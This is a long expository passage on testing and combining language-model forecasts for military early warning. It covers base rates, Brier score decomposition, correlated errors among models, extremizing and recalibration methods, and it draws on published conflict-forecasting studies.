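Heuer gives good reasons to doubt that telling a model to watch for deception is enough. A suspicious analyst trusts all the evidence less and so relies more on preconceptions. If the deception was designed to fit those preconceptions, the analyst will reject the true reports because they don't fit. Whaley found ten cases in which an enemy obtained detailed plans before an attack. The enemy believed all five sets that were fake and rejected four of the five that were genuine. In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was most likely cover for an Egyptian attack.

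Language models may overreact in the same way. Pradhan and Goley concluded that prompts to check statistics mostly produced blanket scepticism. A tester should therefore run the honest files with and without the deception warning that the deployed tool will use, and count any loss of accuracy as a drawback of the warning.

The right amount of suspicion depends on how common planted reports are. If the chance is 5 percent instead of 30, the correct answer in the brigade example is 73 percent, and a model that still gives 52 percent is underconfident by 21 points. Nobody knows the true rate in advance, and Heuer warns that people probably overestimate it because successful deceptions are memorable. Separate scores for seeded and honest files let a commander estimate a model's overconfidence at different rates. If the remaining files were honest, Model A would be overconfident by about 4 points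 with 5 percent of its files seeded, and by about 12 points with 30 percent.

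## Testing warnings of rare events

Most of a good warning system's warnings can be false alarms, simply because attacks are rare. Suppose an attack occurs in 1 percent of weeks. A warner, which could be a model or a person, gives warning of 90 percent of attacks and raises false alarms in 5 percent of quiet weeks. Over 2,000 weeks, that would produce these results:

| | Attack | No attack | Total |
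|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 99 | 117 |
| No warning | 2 | 1,881 | 1,883 |

Only 18 of the 117 warnings, about 15 percent, come before an attack. The warnings are still informative, because a warning raises the chance of an attack from 1 to 15 percent and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.1 percent. The warner would be overconfident only if it called an attack "likely" each time it gave a warning. For half the warnings to be right, false alarms would have to fall from 5 percent of quiet weeks to about 0.9 percent.

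A tester should check what a vendor means by "false alarm rate". Some people use it for the share of quiet weeks with a warning, which is 5 percent here, and others for the share of warnings that were false, which is 85 percent.

The mix of cases matters just as much. In a test with equal numbers of attack weeks and quiet weeks, 95 percent of this warner's warnings would be right. Such a test can still measure how often the warner catches attacks and how often it raises false alarms, but the tester must recalculate the share of correct warnings with the real base rate.

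### What the scores reward

If an event occurs in 1 percent of weeks, a model that forecasts a 1 percent probability every week is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.0099, but it never identifies a dangerous week. A model that always forecasts 0 percent has a Brier score of 0.0100 and an ECE of only 0.01. Both Brier scores look excellent beside the scores of 0.1 to 0.3 that are common on other questions.

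Splitting the Brier score into three parts shows why. The tester groups the forecasts by their stated probability. Suppose group $g$ holds a share $s_g$ of the forecasts, all with the probability $f_g$, and a share $r_g$ of its events happen. The group's average score is a penalty for miscalibration, $(f_g-r_g)^2$, plus $r_g(1-r_g)$. If $b$ is the overall base rate, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows that the second part averages $b(1-b)$ minus the variance of the groups' event rates. The whole score is therefore

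$$\text{Brier}=b(1-b)+\sum_g s_g(f_g-r_g)^2-\sum_g s_g(r_g-b)^2.$$

The three terms are, in order, uncertainty, reliability and resolution.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this split in 1973. "Reliability" here measures miscalibration, so lower is better, and is unrelated to the reliability of a source. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and equals the score for always stating that rate. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out that a forecast is useful by this standard only if its resolution is larger than its reliability term.

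With a base rate of 1 percent, uncertainty is 0.0099 for every forecaster. The table also includes the logarithmic score and average precision. Higher is better for resolution and average precision, and lower is better for the rest.

| Forecast | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every week | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.056 | 0.01 |
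| 0% every week | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0100 | infinite | 0.01 |
| 15% with a warning, 0.1% without | 0 | 0.0013 | 0.0086 | 0.033 | 0.14 |
| 90% with a warning, 0.1% without | 0.0326 | 0.0013 | 0.0412 | 0.123 | 0.14 |

The last two rows show the same warnings with different probabilities. The calibrated version's Brier score is 13 percent better than the constant forecast's, while the overconfident version's is four times as bad as the constant forecast's.

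The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, averaged over all cases. Like the Brier score, it rewards honest probabilities, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that it splits into the same three parts. But it is much more sensitive than the Brier score to errors near zero. If a model assigns a probability of 0.1 percent to attacks that really have a 1 percent chance, its expected Brier score worsens by less than 1 percent and its logarithmic score by about 25 percent. A single attack after a forecast of zero makes the average infinite, so the tester should set a minimum probability, such as 0.1 percent, before seeing any outcomes.

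Precision is the share of warnings that were right, and recall is the share of attacks that had a warning. Average precision summarizes how precision changes as the warner lowers its threshold and catches more attacks. It is higher when a model ranks attack weeks above quiet ones, and it ignores calibration, so the last two rows have the same value. AUC is the chance that a random attack week gets a higher probability than a random quiet week. This warner's AUC is 0.925, compared with 0.5 for guessing, yet 85 percent of its warnings are false. A vendor who quotes only AUC gives buyers little information about how many false alarms to expect.

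Comparing forecasts with the base rate matters for more common events too. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 settled prediction-market questions, without giving them news or market prices. On the later questions, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, while always giving the base rate would score about 0.216. The smallest model did worse than the base rate. On the 34 later questions about geopolitics, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. The paper doesn't give the base rate for those 34 questions, so even Opus 4.1 might have scored well only because few of the events happened.

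### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a model gives many events a 2 percent chance, but they happen 5 percent of the time. A tester could collect 200 independent forecasts of 2 percent and fail the model if eight or more of the events happened. A calibrated model would fail about 5 percent of the time, and the miscalibrated one about 79 percent of the time. With 52 forecasts, one for each week of a year, the tester would need a threshold of four events to keep a calibrated model's chance of failing at or below about 5 percent, and would catch the miscalibrated one only about 26 percent of the time.

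Measuring the share of attacks that a forecaster warns of is harder still, because only weeks with attacks provide data. If the true share is 90 percent, a margin of error of ten percentage points requires about 35 attacks. At one attack per hundred weeks, collecting that many would take about 67 years.

Testing for longer is the simplest way to get more cases, but 200 weekly forecasts for one country take almost four years, and the model will probably have been replaced by then. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) had only 59 monthly cases per country, few of them escalations.

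Adding countries is faster, although wars and crises spread across borders, so the cases are not independent. If a test covers $m$ countries each month and the outcomes in any two have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ cases tell the tester about as much as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 22 countries and a correlation of only 0.05, 660 cases are worth about 320.

Evaluators can also get more outcomes by testing a model on lesser events of the same kind, such as border raids instead of invasions. This tests whether the model can interpret the same sources about the same armies. But a state may hide its preparations for an invasion more carefully than those for a raid, so good calibration on raids is only weak evidence of good calibration on invasions.

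Only historical replays can practically provide a test with many attacks. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, asked research teams to forecast deaths in armed conflict for one future year and for each year from 2018 to 2023, because one year would supply too little data. They could limit each replay to data from before the forecast year. That works for a statistical model trained only on those data, but a language model needs unpublished cases, because it may have seen the outcomes of published ones in training. The test can include every attack in the archive and a random sample of quiet weeks, as long as the tester weights the results to match the real proportions of attacks and quiet weeks.

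For most tools, live forecasts of less serious events in many countries test calibration better than records of past attacks do, but those records are better for measuring how many attacks the tool misses.

### Two language models and 660 conflict forecasts

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested whether language models can forecast escalation. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o saw only a country's name and the dates, and had to predict whether deaths from armed conflict over the next 30 days would exceed 130 percent of their recent level. The test set had 660 cases, 30 for each of 22 countries, and 132 of them were escalations.

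Nemkova grouped the countries by the number of English-language news articles per conflict event, which ranged from 0.29 for Myanmar to 63.9 for Israel. In the seven least-covered countries, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases, but it occurred in only 53. In the four best-covered countries (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland), GPT-4o never predicted escalation in 120 cases. It missed all five escalations but was still right 96 percent of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model warns of rare events.

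In a second condition, the models also received the number of conflict events in each of three earlier months. The table gives F1, which combines precision ($P$) and recall ($R$) as $2PR/(P+R)$ and is 1 for a perfect forecaster. The logistic regression, a simple statistical model, used eleven features of recent violence, and its inputs did not identify the country.

| Forecaster | Least covered | Middle | Best covered |
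|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 |
| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 |
| Llama, no evidence | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 |
| GPT-4o, no evidence | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 |
| Llama, with evidence | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 |
| GPT-4o, with evidence | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 |

Both models scored lower with evidence except in the best-covered countries, where GPT-4o caught three of the five escalations with evidence and none without it. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting. The country results support this for the models without evidence, since Llama then answered "yes" in all 30 cases for 13 of the 22 countries.

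The comparison favors the regression, which used recent deaths, the subject of the question, while the models received either no data or counts of events from before that period. Without current news, a forecaster can do little better than repeat each country's base rate, which in a yes-or-no format means giving the same answer for that country every month.

Answering "yes" every time also raises F1 here. With evidence, Llama's precision in the least-covered countries rose from 25 to 30 percent, but its F1 fell because it predicted far fewer escalations. GPT-4o got worse on both measures, with precision falling from 22 to 19 percent. Neither model gave probabilities, so the study can't show whether they were calibrated. Both models are also old. A useful follow-up would repeat the experiment with a current model, ask it for a probability, and supply the features the regression used.

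### Statistical forecasting systems

VIEWS, a public early-warning system run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, is a more demanding standard. It forecasts conflict deaths for each country and, in Africa and the Middle East, for squares of land about 55 kilometres across. According to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), the British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts for internal planning, although PRIO rarely learns how.

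*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) compared the 2020 version of VIEWS with HydraNet, a neural network that uses only past violence, and with a forecast of no change. These are the results for conflicts involving a state, which occur in roughly 0.5 percent of squares in a given month:

| System | Average precision | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.007 |
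| VIEWS | 0.272 | 0.921 | 0.005 |
| HydraNet | 0.304 | 0.907 | 0.009 |

HydraNet had the best average precision in picking out dangerous squares but the worst Brier score. Always forecasting a base rate of 0.5 percent would give a Brier score of about 0.005, which is as good as VIEWS and better than HydraNet. HydraNet's probabilities were probably too high, perhaps because its training gave extra weight to violent places. Recalibration might fix that without changing the ranking of squares.

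Even good systems struggle to predict new wars. Hegre and colleagues report that in an earlier competition, even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in peaceful places, and a forecast of no change beat most of them. The ten country forecasts for 2026 that PRIO published in late 2025 did not include Iran, where a war began at the end of February. VIEWS can also overpredict violence. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which promotes a rival method, gives one example from early 2023, when VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares along the Kenya–Somalia border but only seven squares reached that level.

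Hegre and colleagues asked for a full range of possible death tolls because a single best guess hides the risk of disaster. A 1 percent chance of 120 deaths and a 60 percent chance of two deaths both average 1.2 deaths, but only the first should worry a commander about a massacre. A tester should therefore ask a language model for both the expected number of deaths and the chance that the toll exceeds a threshold, such as 100.

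### Setting a warning threshold

PRIO notes that conflict forecasts are hard to interpret without a threshold or baseline. Meteorologists have a simple rule for setting one, which Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, use as their starting point. If acting costs $C$ and would prevent a loss $L$, then someone who does nothing can expect to lose $pL$, so it pays to act when

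$$p>\frac{C}{L}.$$

Suppose that dispersing the aircraft at a base costs $4 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million in an attack. The commander should disperse them whenever the chance of attack is above 4 percent. If a model estimates the chance at 2 percent when it is really 5 percent, the commander will leave the aircraft in place, and the error will cost $1 million on average.

By this rule, the warner at the start of the section is well worth following. Over 2,000 weeks, ignoring it would cost $2 billion in losses, dispersing every week would cost $8 billion, and following its warnings would cost $668 million for 117 dispersals and two missed attacks. A perfect warner would reduce the cost to $80 million. *Predictability and economic value* measures a forecast's value as its saving divided by the saving from a perfect forecast, which gives 69 percent here. But if each dispersal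 cost $20 million, the threshold would be 20 percent, and following the warnings would cost more than ignoring them.

Different commanders therefore need different thresholds for acting on a warning, which is a good reason for a model to report a probability and leave the decision to them. The consequences of a false alarm or a missed attack are often uncertain too, because mobilizing troops may provoke an attack and there is no agreed way to value lives. If a staff estimates that the threshold is between 2 and 8 percent, the tester should concentrate on calibration in that range, where an error is most likely to change the decision.

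### Prevented attacks and ignored warnings

Warnings that prevent attacks distort precision and recall as well as calibration. Suppose reinforcements deter half of the 18 attacks that the warner predicted. Only nine of its 117 warnings then come before an attack, so its precision falls from 15 to 8 percent, even though its warnings helped prevent nine attacks. Its recall also appears to fall, from 90 to 82 percent, because the deterred attacks are no longer counted while the two missed ones still are.

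Dispersing aircraft after a warning may limit the damage without stopping the attack, in which case the warning can still be scored normally. The tester should therefore record what commanders did after each warning and separately score the warnings that led to deterrent responses. The tester could also run the model for some months without showing anyone its warnings. This prevents the warnings from affecting the outcomes, but it is acceptable only while the staff still relies on its existing warning system.

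False alarms can also make people stop responding. In Roulston and Smith's version of the fable of the boy who cried wolf, responding costs the villagers $60, and the wolf would eat $600 worth of sheep. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever the probability of an attack is at least 10 percent, even though as many as 90 percent of his warnings could be false.

Roulston and Smith then assume that people are more likely to obey warnings when the threshold for issuing them is higher. In their simplest model, the share who obey equals the threshold, and forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. When acting costs little, the best threshold rises to $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 58 percent, close to the 60 percent that Britain's severe weather service used for early warnings at the time.

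Raising the warning threshold does little for rare events. Roulston and Smith find that it reduces expected costs by less than 5 percent when high probabilities are rare and users strongly dislike false alarms. The warner in the example never gives a probability above 15 percent, so with a threshold of 58 percent it would never issue a warning. Roulston and Smith also assumed the link between false alarms and obedience rather than measuring it.

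A staff can measure the effect of false alarms in exercises by recording how often, and how quickly, officers act on a warning after several of them. It can give half the officers a plain alert and the other half the same alert with a probability, such as "15 percent", beside it. If the second group keeps responding for longer, the tool should show the probability with every warning.

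## Combining the judgments of several models

A staff that doubts one model's warning can ask several models the same question and average their probabilities. Averaging helps when the models make different mistakes, because an estimate that is too high then offsets one that is too low. But models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, and a commander who hears that five of them agree may become much more confident than the evidence justifies.

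### The effective number of judges

Suppose one model gives an attack a 60 percent chance, another gives it 90 percent, and the attack happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, but a forecast of 75 percent would have scored 0.0625. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, explain the gain with an identity from 1994. If $n$ models give probabilities $p_i$ with the average $\bar p$, and the outcome is $o$, then

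$$(\bar p-o)^2=\frac1n\sum_i(p_i-o)^2-\frac1n\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

The average of several models' probability forecasts never has a worse Brier score than the models have on average, though it can easily score worse than the best model. The improvement equals the mean squared difference between the models' forecasts and their average, so a tester can calculate it before the outcome is known. If ten models typically differ from their average by two percentage points, averaging improves the Brier score by only 0.0004.

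Correlated errors limit the gain. If $n$ judges make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of $r$, their average is as accurate as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent judges. This is the formula that discounted forecasts for neighbouring countries. Ten models with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.6 judges, and a thousand would be worth only 1.7. A lean that all the models share, such as expecting "no" too often, doesn't shrink at all.

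### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models and found that when two of them both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. A buyer therefore can't judge whether two models make independent errors just from knowing which companies made them. For example, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

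Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 open models. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. The models' mistakes still became more similar as capability rose. Neither study covers the models of late 2026, but the trend is a reason to expect them to share more mistakes than earlier models did.

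Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula above to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which resembles checking a claim against a report. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

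In that study, majority votes did little better than the best single model, or did worse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same with fifteen models.

| Task | Models | Majority vote correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task, other sentences | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which of two explanations fits? | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
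| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

These comparisons slightly favor the best single model over the vote, because that model is picked after the answers are known. In Kohli's study, the best model was Qwen3-32B on the first set of sentences and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. A staff that chose its model from the first results would have used the wrong one on the second set, and a panel at least protects against a bad choice.

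Forecasts seem to be even more alike. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 settled Metaculus questions and measured each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which would make the three models worth about 1.2 independent judges. Spiro compares the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, which comes from earlier research on other questions.

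That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because chance affects every forecaster's errors. If two models both assign a probability of about 50 percent to heads on each toss of a fair coin, their errors have a correlation of nearly 1, even though neither has made a mistake. Some of the 0.77 correlation therefore reflects uncertainty that no forecaster could have removed. The models also could not search the news, so they all lacked information about recent events.

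### What agreement justifies

Suppose three models each start from even odds that a brigade has received its bridging equipment, and each raises its estimate to 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1, after reading one source. If one model read a satellite image, another an intercepted message and the third an informant's report, and the three sources are independent, the odds multiply to 64 to 1, or 98 percent. If all three read the same informant's report, the staff has only one piece of evidence, and the combined probability stays at 80 percent.

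The plain average is 80 percent in both cases, so it is underconfident when the evidence is separate. Forecasters correct this by extremizing, which means pushing the average towards 0 or 1. The usual formula raises the odds to a power $a$:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{a}.$$

Raising the odds to a power of 3 turns 80 percent into 98 percent, while a power of 1 leaves it unchanged. The right power is the effective number of judges when the prior odds are even, the models weigh their own evidence correctly, and the errors in that evidence are normally distributed with correlation $r$ between models.

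| Correlation of the errors in the evidence | Effective number of three judges | Justified probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 98% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 95% |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 87% |
| 1 | 1 | 80% |

A staff that treats three models as independent when their correlation is 0.6 would report 98 percent instead of the correct 87 percent. Extremizing also magnifies any overconfidence the models already have, so it is a poor choice for models that state 95 percent confidence in nearly everything.

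In warning work, the formula can move a forecast in the wrong direction. Independent evidence should move a forecast away from the base rate, but the formula moves it away from 50 percent. Suppose attacks occur in 1 percent of weeks, and three models with independent evidence each give a 10 percent chance. Each model's evidence multiplies the odds by 11. Together, the three multiply the odds by 1,331, raising the chance of attack to 93 percent. The usual formula with a power of 3 would combine the same forecasts into a 0.1 percent chance. A tester should check whether a vendor's software moves forecasts away from the base rate or from 50 percent.

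### Why 274 bots did worse than ten

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) popularized the idea of a model crowd. Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of twelve models and found it roughly as accurate as that of a tournament crowd of about 900 people, although the models didn't search the news. Later tournaments show that a larger crowd isn't always better.

Wilson reports that in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A score of −12.08 corresponds to giving the true outcome a probability about 11 percent lower than the professionals did. The spring results, in Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), were similar. The top bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored about −2, and larger teams did worse until the decline levelled off at around 50 bots.

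Neither shared error nor weak bots can explain this drop alone. If the other 264 bots had been as good as the top ten and made the same mistakes, adding them would have changed little. If the bots had been weak but their errors independent, those errors would mostly have cancelled out in so large a crowd.

A rough calculation shows how the size and correlation of the bots' errors affect their average. Suppose the top ten's errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, so that their average has a variance of 0.64. Suppose also that the other bots' errors are twice as large, with a variance of 4. If the other bots' errors are independent of each other and of the top ten's, the average of all 274 bots has a variance of 0.015, far lower than the top ten's. If every pair of bots has a correlation of 0.6, the variance is 2.3, much higher than the top ten's. The tournament used medians for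 yes-or-no questions, but the same logic applies.

The best explanation is therefore that the full crowd included many weak bots that tended to be wrong in the same direction. This is plausible because in the spring Metaculus itself ran more than 60 of the 173 bots with the same prompt. Many weak bots may also have stayed near 50 percent, which would make the median too cautious, and extremizing would then recover some of the loss. Metaculus could test whether team size matters by scoring random teams of ten drawn from all 274 bots. If those teams do as badly as the full crowd, the difference comes from the quality of the members rather than the size of the team.

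### More samples or more developers

Running one model twenty times keeps the result from depending on a single lucky or unlucky answer, but it doesn't correct a misunderstanding that appears in every run. Aitchison and colleagues, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, studied how to divide five forecasts per question among five models. On 113 questions, they tried every combination with at most three forecasts from any one model. The best combination had two forecasts from a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to forecast, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

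Grok was the third most accurate model, but its forecasts differed most from those of the other commercial models. The best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where perfect forecasts score 100. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points. Each model could contribute at most three forecasts, which ruled out a team made up of one model, so the study can't show that such a team would score lower. The researchers chose the best of 101 teams on the same questions they used to score it and gave no confidence intervals, so its advantage may be smaller on new questions.

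A pair of cheaper models may forecast about as well as the strongest single model. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combined forecasts from ForecastBench in 16 groups, leaving out the strongest forecaster in each. With weights learned from earlier questions, at least one pair matched or beat the strongest forecaster in 11 groups and came within 5 percent of its Brier score in the other five. Adding more models didn't consistently help. A pair could therefore be useful on a closed network that can't run the strongest commercial model. But the groups averaged about 70 pairs each, and some pairs would look good by luck, so a buyer should choose a pair on one set of questions and test it on another.

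It is unclear how much a panel gains from carefully weighting its models' judgments. Kohli found that established methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when the methods could use the correct answers. Peng and colleagues cite a study of fifteen models by Douven in which learned combinations beat each individual model. The two studies used different tasks, and Kohli's models cast votes while Douven's gave probabilities, which also show how strongly each model favors an answer.

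### Debate, and teams that include people

Models can also read one another's answers and revise their own. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that this improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model. The obvious explanation is that different models make different mistakes, while a copy has little to add, but the study behind the finding didn't measure whether this was the reason.

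Agreement after a debate is much weaker evidence than agreement before it. Suppose three models start at 40, 75 and 95 percent, read each other's answers and all settle on 70. The average was already 70, so the debate produced agreement without improving the combined estimate. The tester should have each model answer without seeing the others, save those answers, and score the averages from before and after the debate. If the later average scores no better, the debate has only made the answers look more certain.

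Using another model to judge the debate reintroduces shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate. Kim and colleagues explain that a judge will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

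An analyst may add more independent judgment than another model would. If the analyst is as accurate as the model and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the two are equivalent to 1.7 independent judges, compared with 1.1 for two models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77. The survey describes a preregistered study in which AI assistance improved people's forecasts even when researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident. The study doesn't show why, and people may have benefited just from thinking about the question again.

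The advantage disappears if the analysts all copy the same chatbot. Spiro looked for this on Metaculus, in 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but their movement towards the truth explained this. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, with a crowd Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model (lower is better). Junior analysts under time pressure may well defer more to a chatbot, so each analyst should record a probability before opening it.

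### Testing a combined forecast

The tester needs a set of resolved questions that every model answered separately. A model's error on each question is its probability minus the outcome, and the average correlation between the errors of all pairs of models gives the effective number of judges. With 100 questions, a measured correlation of 0.6 has a margin of error of about 0.13, so the effective number for ten models could be between 1.3 and 1.9. Invented files in which the tester knows the correct probability, like those used to test for deception, give a cleaner measure, because subtracting that probability instead of the outcome removes luck from the error.

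The choice of sources matters as much as the choice of models. If ten models copy the same market price, a problem Good Judgment raised about ForecastBench, they supply only one judgment. If ten models read the same planted report, it will mislead them all. Metaculus reports that winning bots in its tournaments used about 1.7 distinct research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others, though the winners' makers may simply have been more careful in general.

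The tester can find out where the shared error comes from by running the models once on the same file and once on files drawn from different sources. If the correlation between their errors falls sharply with different files, the staff should divide its sources among the models. If it barely falls, the cause is probably the models' training, and new sources won't help much. One model should still read everything, because a model that has seen only one of two reports can't notice a connection between them.

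The combined figure should appear with each model's own estimate. An average of 70 percent can come from estimates of 68, 70 and 72 or of 40, 75 and 95, and a commander who sees the second set has good reason to ask for more intelligence collection. Testers can check whether the average is less accurate on questions where the models disagree. If it is, a wide range is a useful warning. But when the models share sources and training, a narrow range is only weak evidence that the average is accurate.

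Recalibration has to come after the forecasts are combined. Correcting each model beforehand isn't enough, because even three perfectly calibrated models with separate evidence produce an underconfident average. The tester can fit the power $a$ on half of the resolved questions, measuring forecasts from the base rate if the events are rare, and then score the result on the other half against the plain average and the single model that did best on the first half. A fitted power near 1 means that the models add little separate evidence or that their overconfidence has offset its effect. The tester needs to fit the power again after replacing a model or giving two of them the same new source.

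## Correcting confidence and deciding when a model should not answer

The fitted power that corrects a combined forecast can also correct a forecast from a single model. A tester who finds a model overconfident can collect its past probabilities, compare them with outcomes and fit a rule that adjusts each new one. This method, called recalibration, requires no access to the model's weights.

### Three ways to recalibrate

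Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each probability by one number, $T$:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Temperature scaling divides the natural logarithm of the odds by a constant, $T$. A probability of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.20. If $T$ is 2, the result is 1.10, which means odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75 percent. Values of $T$ above 1 move every probability towards 50 percent but never past it. This is a problem on open questions, where a model may state 90 percent and be right 30 percent of the time.

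Platt scaling avoids that limit by fitting a slope $a$ and a shift $b$:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b.$$

With $a$ at 0.5 and $b$ at −1.5, a stated 90 percent becomes 40 percent.

Isotonic regression replaces the formula with a step function that never decreases. Suppose equal numbers of past statements were made with 70, 80 and 90 percent confidence, and 50, 45 and 70 percent of them came true. Because the 80 percent group came true less often than the 70 percent group, the method merges the two and averages their rates. It then corrects new confidence figures of 70 and 80 percent to 47.5 percent, and 90 percent to 70 percent.

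All three methods work on stated probabilities alone. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted them to half of the stated figures from small open models and measured the ECE on the other half:

| Model and questions | Uncorrected | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA (open questions) | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQ-Open (open questions) | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 |
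| Llama-3.2-3B, NQ-Open (open questions) | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 |

Temperature scaling did well only on the multiple-choice test. The errors it left on the open questions are about the same as those of a model that had 50 percent confidence in every answer and was right 20 to 25 percent of the time, so the likely reason is that temperature scaling could not lower confidence below 50 percent.

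Isotonic regression did worse than Platt scaling in all four rows, possibly because it must estimate more from the same data. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) says that it tends to overfit small datasets. A step in its fitted curve has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points if it is based on ten past cases, and about ten points if it is based on 100. As a rule of thumb, a tester might want 100 to 200 resolved questions for temperature scaling, a few hundred for Platt scaling and 1,000 or more for isotonic regression.

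A staircase correction can also produce probabilities of exactly 0 or 100 percent, and a single wrong forecast at either value would make the logarithmic score infinite. *Pinocchio* (2026) therefore limits the corrected probabilities to between 1 and 99 percent. For weekly warnings of an attack, a floor of 1 percent may be too high.

### What a correction cannot add

In the earlier example, a model gave 90 percent to each of ten statements, six of which were true. A temperature of about 5.4 lowers each 90 percent to 60 percent, which removes the overconfidence. But the true and false statements still have the same probability, so a commander knows how many to expect to be false on average but cannot tell which ones they are.

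Even when a model's confidence figures vary, rescaling them does not make them better at separating true statements from false ones. Temperature and Platt scaling keep statements in the same order as long as the slope is positive, and isotonic regression can only give neighbouring statements the same confidence. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the fitted Platt slope was positive for all 22 combinations of model and task, so keeping the most confident half of the answers would have kept the same answers before and after the correction. Better separation requires better evidence, a better model or a different confidence signal, such as agreement among repeated answers.

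### Recalibration on conflict reports from West Africa

The test closest to intelligence work is in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026). Four small open models sorted descriptions of events in Nigeria and Cameroon into six categories, including battle, protest and violence against civilians. The correct answer was the event's category in the ACLED conflict database. Isotonic regression cut the models' Brier scores by an average of 17.2 percent for Nigeria and 27.7 percent for Cameroon. Temperature scaling improved them by less than 0.001.

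The models were classifying past events from descriptions. Forecasting the next attack is a different task, and these percentages are weak evidence of how much recalibration would help there.

Muki and Owolabi say the methods differed because the distortion was uneven, which a single number can't correct. For Cameroon, the staircase turned every Llama figure below 80 percent into 15 percent. For Nigeria, it turned every Mistral figure below 75 percent into zero. A zero can only mean that no past case in that range came out positive, so it is too certain to use as it stands. The curves also differed between the two countries, which is a reason not to carry a correction from one theatre to another.

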